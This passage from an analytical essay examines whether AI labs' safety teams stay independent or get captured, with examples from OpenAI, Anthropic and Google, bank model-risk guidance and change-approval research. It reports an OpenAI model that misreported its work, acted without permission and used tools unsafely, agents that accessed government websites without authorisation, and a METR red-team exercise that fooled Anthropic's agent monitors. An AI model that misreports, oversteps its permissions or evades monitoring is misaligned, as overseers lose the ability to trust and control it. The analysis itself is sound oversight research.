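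It is not clear who made these decisions. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, and did not include the advisory group's recommendation in them. Under the framework, Sam Altman or his delegate must have approved the release. The advisory group may have demanded the delay, or executives may have proposed it after the embarrassment over Hugging Face.

### The launch OpenAI dropped

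More is public about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) broke the story on 28 September in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writing that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued without asking users for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

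Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained in a public statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026). Beaumont's article, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company planned to work on the safety of later models instead. One of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November, when the research group Epoch AI published its test results.

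This is better evidence of a working safety function than the August delay. Researchers objected to a more capable model at most a few weeks before its planned launch, and the company listened. A team whose goal had become faster deployment could have recommended launching in October with the extra monitoring OpenAI had already built for Astra.

OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Altman had already joined calls for the industry to slow down. The researchers' objection therefore matched their chief executive's public position, which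 makes this an easier test of the safety rules than if he had wanted the launch.

Anthropic did something partly similar in June 2026, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Releasing a safer version of a model is often better than cancelling it, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have stopped a launch.

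In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety commitments, and so possibly California's AI safety law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the claim. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in penalties. Whether or not the allegation is true, the possibility of a fine gives safety staff an argument for keeping such commitments that does not depend on an executive's goodwill.

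OpenAI has since put its legal commitments into a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. A lawyer might therefore argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework isn't legally binding. However, the two documents overlap, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a launch.

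### Rules that changed as the limits came closer

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the old version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, which staff determined by repeating the capability tests with those safeguards on. The new version lets OpenAI release a model with High capability if the advisory group finds that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and leadership agrees.

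OpenAI gave a good technical reason for the change. A protected model may refuse a question during a test but answer it for someone who finds the right trick, so repeating the tests can make the model look safer than it is. The new framework requires a closer examination of each safeguard, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stronger requirements. But the old rule produced a score that could block a release. The new one depends more on people's judgement of what is sufficient, which those who want to launch can influence more easily than a score.

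The change mattered sooner because of when it was made. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risks of severe harm. By June, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

In the same revision, OpenAI also explained why it was adapting its reviews to the pace of launches. It was releasing better models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, with deeper examinations from time to time. Automated tests can be excellent, and running them on every model may catch more problems than occasional expert studies. But OpenAI took the faster launches as given, as Mark Chen did in his later remarks about shorter release cycles.

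The most disputed provision lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

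A reasonable argument for OpenAI's rule is that strict limits on its model may mainly inconvenience honest users if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everybody. Suppose Calder's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse its agent, a second lab's stop 80% and a third lab's stop only 40%. If Calder and the second lab both had OpenAI's rule, each could argue for lowering its figure to just above 40%. The rule's condition on overall risk should prevent that, but each lab could honestly find that weakening its own safeguards added little risk, even if the combined effect was large.

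The provision would also put reviewers in a difficult position, because every launch by a rival would give product managers a new argument for weaker safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the provision in any of its statements about the Astra delay. Even when the provision isn't used, the advisory group considers, among other factors, the danger that rivals' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

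Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic argued, as quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Rosenbacke and colleagues concede much the same point about a lab that pauses alone.

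That argument is strongest for a long pause. OpenAI's pauses that summer lasted weeks, and it still released the most capable model it had ever made widely available. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause briefly and dropped only the open-ended one. It can still choose to pause, but a safety researcher there can no longer point to a written commitment and has to persuade executives that stopping is wise in each case, while competitors carry on.

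In November 2026 Anthropic reached another threshold in its policy, this one for progress accelerated by AI. The policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended filing to sell shares, dated 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, basing its conclusion on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before.

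Declaring a threshold based on a forecast is cautious, as was OpenAI's decision to act before it was sure about Astra. OpenAI paused work within a day of reaching its conclusion. Anthropic informed investors and the public about a risk, but it had already withdrawn the promise that might have led it to pause over such a finding.

Google's best-known lapse came in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing the usual report on its safety tests. It published a short report about three weeks later, in mid-April. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use it. During those three weeks, outsiders could not check whether Google's safety staff had found a reason to wait. The late report does not prove that the tests were late or that anyone ignored them.

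Safety staff have some say in changes to these rules, but less than executives. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, then leadership decides, as it does for launches. The legal department oversees changes to the newer Frontier Governance Framework, and material changes go to the board's safety committee for oversight. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days of the update, so a new rule may apply to a model before the reasons are public.

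### How much a held launch proves

A delayed or stopped launch is fairly good evidence that a company still has some safety function, because somebody had to find the problem and have enough access to describe it. It is weaker evidence that the safety team is independent, since executives may stop a launch for their own reasons.

A cancelled launch is weaker evidence of an independent safety team during a scandal than in a quiet month. Suppose an outsider thinks Calder's safety team is equally likely to be independent or converted. During a scandal, Calder might cancel a flawed launch 60% of the time with an independent team and 30% of the time with a converted one, because frightened executives would sometimes cancel it anyway. A cancellation would then raise the chance that the team is independent from 50% to 67%. In a quiet month, the figures might be 30% and 3%, since hardly anyone except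 an independent team would want to cancel. A cancellation would then raise the chance to 91%.

OpenAI made its two decisions during a summer when much else was happening. The researchers' reported objections to GPT-6.1 Astra make independent judgment more likely than the cancellation alone would, and they are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI's safety staff as a whole had come to favour faster deployment. They are weaker evidence about the staff's power, because both times, as far as outsiders can tell, the chief executive ended up agreeing with the people who wanted to wait. If he had disagreed, he could have launched under OpenAI's framework unless the board reversed his decision.

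## When is it right for a safety function to make deployment faster?

A safety team can do its job well and still shorten the wait for a launch. It might catch a fault early enough for engineers to fix it before the release date, or take an hour to answer a question that used to take a week. OpenAI gave a similar reason for merging its safety and research teams in July 2026. It is difficult to distinguish this help from the kind that speeds up a launch by requiring less proof that the product is safe.

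### Cold water and an empty gun

If Calder's reviewers first see the bill-paying agent a week before its release, they can do little except approve or delay it. If they see the design in January, they can suggest that the agent ask the customer before paying a new supplier, a change that might take an engineer two days to build. Managers are also likely to avoid reviewers who only cause delays, and the reviewers then hear about the next product even later.

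David Woods, a safety researcher who drew on the Columbia investigation, describes a problem he calls "cold water and an empty gun" in *How to design a safety organization* (2012). Safety staff pour cold water on a project by raising questions that halt it. But when managers ask how to make the work safer within their deadlines and budgets, the staff have little to offer, so their gun is empty. Managers may listen to them for a while after an accident, then push them aside as the memory fades.

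Congressional staff who were checking NASA's reforms asked Woods how to design something better. He answered that a safety organisation has to be four things:

- **Independent:** it challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk.
- **Involved:** it takes part in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and judging whether a system is ready.
- **Informed:** it actively finds out how people really do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine.
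- **Informative:** it uses what it learns to change how the organisation sees its risks and where it spends money on reducing them.

Woods stresses that these requirements conflict. A safety chief who reports to the top of the organisation may lose touch with operations, while staff who help make daily decisions can find it harder to question those decisions. He does not think an organisation can settle the conflict permanently, and he expects periods when senior managers try to dominate the safety staff. He would help the safety staff resist by funding them independently of headquarters and choosing their leaders outside the normal chain of command.

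He would also give them enough money to help fix the problems they find. At Calder, the engineers needed until July to stop strangers' hidden instructions from controlling the agent. A safety team with its own engineers might have helped them finish by mid-June. The launch would then have come two weeks sooner because the agent would have been safe sooner.

Woods developed his criteria from accident investigations and theory, and did not test whether organisations that met them had fewer accidents. But the criteria do explain why moving a safety team closer to the business is not enough on its own. Mikes's strategic advisors were closely involved in their banks' plans and were still supposed to argue against them.

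### What can go down the drain

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes safety staff who got results mainly by knowing the people they oversaw. Huising, Silbey and a team of researchers spent six years observing "Eastern", their name for an American university with more than 500 laboratories. Federal environmental inspectors had recorded more than 3,000 violations there in 1999, all but one of them minor. The university promised to build a new safety system and placed coordinators in its academic departments to inspect laboratories and help scientists follow the rules.

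The coordinators knew less about the hazards than the university's specialists did, and the specialists mostly ignored the coordinators. Scientists wanted to know, for example, what they could pour down the sink. The specialists had always answered that question separately for each laboratory, without explaining why the answers differed. So the coordinators asked scientists, maintenance workers, contacts at other universities and a spouse.

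They discovered that many scientists believed tanks in the basement purified whatever they poured away. Some buildings had such tanks, but others had never had them or had lost them during renovations. Scientists had carried habits that were legal in one building into others where they were illegal.

The coordinators pushed for a sticker above the sinks, listing eleven categories of substance that could go down the drain. Scientists had to bottle everything else for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would create more waste than necessary. The list was deliberately cautious, because the coordinators preferred a simple rule that most people would follow to a perfect one that few understood. Scientists could now check the sticker to see what they could pour away, and in some laboratories its rules were stricter than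 the old advice.

The inspectors later declared the university compliant, although it still did not follow every rule perfectly. Huising and Silbey think three conditions made this possible: a credible threat of outside inspection, unscheduled time to investigate, and bosses who left the coordinators free to do so. The threat of inspection matters most for the comparison with a captured team. Like the complaint handlers Edelman studied, the coordinators adapted the law to their workplace, but they knew that an outsider would check the result.

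The study covers only one university, Eastern, which Huising and Silbey chose partly because its leaders were committed to the environment. Eastern had no record of spills or toxic emissions before the inspection, so the study is evidence of better compliance but not of fewer accidents. Its coordinators also dealt with questions that came up every week. A safety team at an AI lab may have to prevent a disaster that has never happened, so its contacts in the product group can't draw on experience to tell the team what to look for.

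### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The largest body of evidence against distant reviewers comes from ordinary software. Many companies require a manager or a committee outside the development team (a change advisory board) to approve each change before customers get it. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) examined whether this helps, as part of a study of DevOps, a way of working in which the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both tasks.

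The researchers used four annual surveys from 2014 to 2017. According to *Chapter 15*, a set of notes on the book, these produced more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. The researchers could not draw a random sample because no list of everyone who works in DevOps exists, so they recruited people through mailing lists and social media and encouraged them to invite others.

Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a finding that outside approval went with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but "had no correlation with change fail rate". DORA, a research programme run by Google Cloud, reported much the same from its 2019 survey. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* offers a plausible explanation. When approval takes weeks, developers save up their changes and release them together. A large release has more ways to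 go wrong, and when one does, developers have to work out which of perhaps thirty changes was responsible.

Approval boards could reduce failures even if a survey finds no correlation between having a board and failure rate. As Octopus Deploy notes, some companies introduce boards after a series of failures. Suppose these companies had an average failure rate of 30%, and their boards cut it to 20%. If companies without boards also averaged 20%, a survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though the boards had prevented a third of the failures.

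The measure is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Apache DevLake's *DORA* defines the failure rate as the share of deployments that cause an incident, so a broken button can count as much as an emptied bank account. Failures are also common. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives rates below 15% for the best teams and 46–60% for the worst. If Calder made 1,000 changes a year, 150 might fail, and one of those might let thieves into customers' accounts. A board that prevented only that failure might be the most valuable committee in the company, but it would lower the rate only from 15% to 14.9%, a change too small for a survey to detect.

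Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had better records to work with. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed more than a million software changes from 2019 and used data from 23 financial firms. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer and less serious problems. Approval boards accepted over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had not rejected any all year. The FCA suggested that many boards were scheduling changes more than checking them, although boards may also have persuaded people to fix changes before a vote.

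The same review does not support dropping oversight. Firms whose change governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower share of failures. Firms that used DevOps for more of their development had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. Failed changes caused 24% of the most severe incidents but only 7.4% of those that affected customers, which is another reason not to count all failures equally.

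DORA recommends keeping oversight, with colleagues reviewing routine changes, automated tests catching common faults, and people giving risky changes extra scrutiny. Senior boards would still decide when an earlier release is worth the business risk. A frontier AI model is usually a risky change. A lab can quickly withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it cannot recover money the model has already helped someone steal.

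### Governance as an enabler

Advocates of these reforms often describe control staff as people who enable the business. DORA wants approval boards to change "from gatekeeper to process architect and information beacon". Forrester's *The New Change Management* recommends automating and decentralising the work. Many of these advocates have something to sell. Forrester sells research and advice to technology managers, and Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing changes. Google Cloud rents out computing, and DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) reported that cloud use predicted better performance.

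Those interests are a reason to check the claims, some of which hold up. Forrester found no link between sending every change to a board and having fewer failures, but it did find a strong link between good change management and systems that stayed available. A company that heard only the first finding could buy the software and disband the board without replacing its checks.

In April 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which told American federal agencies to "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation". It also required each agency to have a Chief AI Officer to "champion" its AI goals. The better-known description of these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy;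 the memorandum does not use the word "advocates".

The officers' job already combined promoting innovation with managing risks. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* quotes earlier guidance, under President Biden's 2023 order, that gave them both responsibilities. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises what the two administrations have in common. The fact sheet also limits the officers' promotional role to lower-risk AI and gives them the task of reducing risks from higher-impact AI.

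Even so, the memorandum concentrates a lot of power in the agency's Chief AI Officer. Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags suspected fraud, and officials would act mainly on the results. The agency must normally test the software first, assess its effects and have someone who did not help develop it review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no veto. The Chief AI Officer promotes AI across the agency, oversees compliance with these rules, and can waive a rule if following it would increase risk overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can also exempt a small, temporary pilot.

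Promoting AI is already half of this officer's job, so the officer can favour faster deployment while still doing the job as assigned. The memorandum does provide some protection by requiring the officer to justify each waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also normally publish a summary, so outsiders can see how often it uses waivers, which is more than they can learn about exceptions at most companies.

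A wider objection to enablement is that speed is much easier to measure than safety, because a fault that reviewers missed may not show up for years. If managers judge reviewers on speed, they will probably start by removing real waste. Once that is gone, reviewers can meet the next target only by checking less.

### A ten-day review cut to four

A safety team can remove waiting time and duplicate work without changing the evidence it requires before launch. If it accepts weaker evidence, it lowers the standard. Either change can cut a review from ten days to four, so readers can't tell from the number of days saved which one the team has made.

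Suppose Calder's review of the bill-paying agent takes ten working days, but the reviewers spend only four of them testing it:

| Part of the review | Before | After | What Calder changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 3 days | None | Product managers book one in advance |
| Copying the same facts onto a second form | 1 day | None | Two departments share one form |
| Running and analysing 200 staged attacks | 4 days | 4 days | Nothing |
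| Waiting for the weekly approval meeting | 2 days | None | The safety lead decides when the results arrive |

The agent still faces 200 attacks and fails if more than two succeed, and the safety lead can still refuse to approve it. A dangerous agent is therefore no more likely to pass than before.

Now suppose there is no waiting to remove, because the testers can run only 20 attacks a day and need all ten days to run 200. To finish in four days, they run 80 attacks but still allow up to two successes, which makes the test much easier to pass. In April, nine of 200 attacks succeeded, or 4.5%. If each attack independently has that chance of success, the agent would pass the full test about 0.5% of the time and the shorter one about 30% of the time.

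Calder could tighten the limit to zero successful attacks. The agent would then pass only about 2.5% of the time, but good products would also fail more often. An agent that only 0.5% of attacks could fool would fail about a third of the time, compared with 8% under the full test. Calder would do better to hire more testers, or to automate the attacks after checking that the automated ones find the same faults.

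Some work that looks like duplication is useful. Entering the same facts on two forms wastes a day, but two reviewers who examine the same agent may notice different problems. If each misses a serious fault 20% of the time, independently of the other, both miss it 4% of the time. Removing one reviewer to save three days would make Calder five times as likely to miss the fault.

Lowering the evidence required can also be the right decision. An agent that only suggests meeting times does not need the same tests as one that pays bills, and a company may learn that one of its tests never finds anything. Calder should then say openly that it is changing the standard and give a reason based on the danger involved. It is a warning sign if the reason is the schedule. For example, the head of Google's ethics reviewers reportedly linked a lower score for fairness to the pace of releases.

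Faster reviews can increase the total risk even if the standard for each launch stays the same. The earlier estimate assumed a 2% risk of serious failure for each launch Robinson worked on. At that rate, if shorter reviews let Calder go from 12 launches a year to 30, the chance of at least one serious failure in a year rises from 21.5% to about 45%. Smaller launches may each carry less risk, as the FCA's findings suggest, but the risk per launch would have to fall to about 0.8% to keep the yearly chance at 21.5%.

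## How can anyone tell whether a safety team has been captured?

It is hard to tell whether a safety team that has never blocked a launch has been captured without knowing how many launches deserved blocking. Suppose Calder's reviewers have examined 40 products and blocked none. If 10% of products deserve blocking, a team that misses nothing would have this record only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). But if product managers fix most faults before review, perhaps only 2% deserve blocking, and the same team would have this record about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

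A converted team that approves everything will always have this record. An outsider who starts out thinking Calder's team is equally likely to be vigilant or converted should therefore put the chance of conversion at 98.5% under the first assumption, but at only 69% under the second. Waiting for more launches would settle the matter slowly. If 2% of products deserve blocking, a vigilant team's chance of never blocking one falls below 5% only after 149 reviews, which would take a lab with 12 launches a year more than twelve years.

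Calder's own files do not show the true rate either, because a reviewer who considers a fault tolerable does not list it as a reason to block.

### Evidence from before the signature

An investigator can learn more from how a team reached its decisions.

| Evidence | What it helps to tell apart | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between the reviewers' draft and the signed version | Reviewers who had no objection, and reviewers whose objection someone removed | Staff, and any auditor, board or regulator that asks for drafts |
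| Thresholds altered shortly before a launch | A standard that changed because of new evidence, and one that changed because of the schedule | The public for published thresholds, staff and auditors for internal ones |
| Time requested and allowed for testing | A team that managers refused more time, and one that stopped asking | Staff, auditors and the board |
| Conditions imposed and later enforced | A conditional approval, and an unconditional one with conditions on paper | Staff, auditors and regulators |
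| Recorded dissent | Agreement and silence | Staff, the board, and regulators that can demand records |
| Known-bad submissions used as tests | A team with few faults to find, and one that lets faults through | Whoever runs the test, usually an auditor or invited outsider |

Seeing the drafts would settle much of the argument over Google's Bard, where the head of the review team reportedly edited out the reviewers' recommendation. But drafts won't expose capture if the reviewers already favoured deployment when they wrote the first one, and staff who know that auditors read drafts may raise their objections aloud instead of in writing. Outsiders can also publish comparisons between versions. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

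When a team changes a threshold, the date of the change matters most. Calder's limit was two successful attacks out of 200. Raising it to ten in April, after nine attacks had succeeded, would need much more justification than raising it in February, when the team might have learned something about email fraud. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their published rules as their models approached the limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. That helps outsiders check which models were near a limit when the thresholds changed. A new threshold can also be stricter than the old one, or replace one that measured the wrong thing.

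The time spent on testing means little unless it is compared with the time the team wanted. If a team asks for six weeks and gets two, management has overruled it. If its requests shrink from six weeks to two over several launches, it may have adopted the product managers' priorities, or it may have automated its tests. More time doesn't always help. METR had only a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. The model was becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure well, so a longer period might not have narrowed the range much.

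Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to enforce a condition. Its classifiers, which are meant to filter out help with biological weapons, were off for 11 months of work by contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also downgraded its own February verdict. The lapse is evidence that nobody was checking this safeguard properly, but a company that publishes such an embarrassing mistake probably still has staff who want to find mistakes.

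A file without dissent may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody thought objecting was worthwhile. Calder could learn more by asking each reviewer to write down her estimate of the risk before the team meets. An anonymous survey, like Boeing's on undue pressure, can collect concerns from people who would not sign an objection.

Known-bad submissions avoid the problem with the 40 approvals because the tester knows how many products should be blocked. Suppose Calder's auditors secretly submit five products with serious hidden faults. A team that blocks 80% of such products would approve all five only about once in 3,000 tests, while a team that blocks 20% would approve all five about a third of the time. Five approvals would be far stronger evidence than 40 ordinary ones. The auditors should also include some sound products, since a team that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect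 score.

METR's June progress report (2026) described a real test of this kind, on software instead of reviewers. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. Human reviewers are harder to test because they may recognise a fake. A captured team may also find the planted fault and approve the product anyway, so the auditors need to record its decision as well as what it noticed.

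### What METR could check at Anthropic

Few outsiders have seen as much of a lab's internal risk work as METR has. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public version of the report left out five passages.

METR was more critical of the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR did not think the report supported its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

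One miscount that makes a model look safer may be an ordinary slip, but a run of them would be more worrying. If honest errors are equally likely to favour the company or count against it, five in a row would all favour it only about 3% of the time.

The August risk report raised a subtler problem. It said publicly that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this factor is the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's policy, measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment.

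According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

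The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt about it. The omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic's risk staff had been captured, because someone at the company had written the doubt down and let METR read it. Outsiders do not know who left it out of the public version, or why.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other labs. Most of the team settled on about two after also considering other evidence. They disclosed that they were not unanimous and that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

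Readers cannot check much of that other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse. Withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially, and an outsider cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

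METR has had less to leave out of its published reports when companies have shown it less. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed the review. A broader exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was more encouraging. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

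People outside a safety team could demand a closer look at its work. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he later endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Even an unredacted copy of METR's assessment would mainly help people judge how fast Anthropic's research is moving. They would need the launch files to find out whether the company's safety staff still object to launches.

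### Grading internal governance

The best-known comparison of the labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

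For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F.

These grades are a poor guide to capture. One of the four indicators behind them covers the company's structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. A strong whistleblowing policy helps a reviewer who wants to report that managers overruled her, but does nothing about a reviewer who is happy with the launch. A company can also score badly because it publishes little.

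The written comments are more useful for judging who controls a launch. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the first step there is to establish whether one exists. The evidence predates OpenAI's reorganisation in July and its decisions to delay one model and drop another.

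### The risk of a false accusation

A team that honestly judges a model safe gives the same approval as a captured team, and it may show some of the same warning signs. It may have shortened its tests because they never found anything, or changed a threshold because the old one was wrong. In its review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic's staff about the risk, although an outsider who saw only the weak evidence might have concluded that they were making excuses for a dangerous model.

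If few teams have converted, even a fairly good warning sign will mostly point to honest ones. Suppose 10 safety teams in 100 have converted, and a late change of threshold occurs at 80% of the converted teams and 20% of the honest ones. Investigators relying on that sign would accuse eight converted teams and 18 honest ones, so 69% of the accused would be innocent. If they also required a second, equally reliable and independent sign, they would accuse about six converted teams and four honest ones. Real signs are seldom independent, though. A rushed launch can cause both shorter testing and a late change of threshold, even when every reviewer wants to slow down.

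A wrong accusation can also do harm. Reviewers who have to prove they are vigilant may block a safe product, and a company that expects investigators to treat every edit as a cover-up may stop keeping drafts. If managers overruled the reviewers, accusing the reviewers of being captured is unfair and draws attention away from the managers who made the decision.

An investigator at Calder could reduce these risks by giving old launch files to outside reviewers, without the release dates or any information about what happened afterwards. If the outside reviewers would have approved nearly everything that Calder's team approved, the team's clean record is probably deserved. If they would have blocked eight of the 40 products, the investigator should ask Calder's team to explain those eight before deciding that it was captured, because the team may have known something that wasn't in the files.

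## What keeps a safety function independent?

American bank supervisors want banks to have "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in the result examine a piece of work critically and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied this idea to the mathematical models banks use, for example, to predict which borrowers will default. The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

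Each condition roughly matches one way a review can fail. A team that managers overrule lacks influence, a dismantled team lacks the people or access it needs to be competent, and a converted team has lost the incentive to object.

To stop a dangerous launch, reviewers must notice the fault, object to it and get their way, so strengthening one of these steps achieves little if another is weak. Suppose Calder's reviewers notice a serious fault 80% of the time, object to 90% of the faults they notice, and get their way half the time. They stop 36% of dangerous launches (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). Giving them stop authority, so that they always get their way, doubles the figure to 72%. But if the team has come to favour faster deployment and objects to only 10% of the faults it notices, stop authority raises the figure only from 4% to 8%.

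### How the bank guidance changed in 2026

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were generally supposed to have each model checked by people who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Supervisors could judge the checkers' influence by how often the checks had led a bank to change a model.

The regulators also warned against relying on users to find a model's faults, because users, like Calder's converted reviewers, seldom question a result that favours them.

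In April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced this guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. But the regulators dropped their advice on checkers' pay and on the authority of control staff to restrict a model. They also wrote that the quality of a check depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. This last point is partly a change of emphasis, since the regulators already judged independence by "actions and outcomes" in the 2011 version.

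The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, the main products of frontier labs. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems.

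Both versions draw on supervisors' experience, and neither cites a study showing that banks with effective challenge had fewer failures. Effective challenge is still a useful idea because it separates conditions that companies often treat as one.

### A direct line to the board

A reviewer is more likely to object if the executive she annoys cannot fire her. Like the Basel guidance, the OCC's *Appendix D to Part 30*, a set of standards for large American banks, requires the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the head of risk. It also requires risk staff to tell the board about significant cases where their assessment of a risk differs from the chief executive's.

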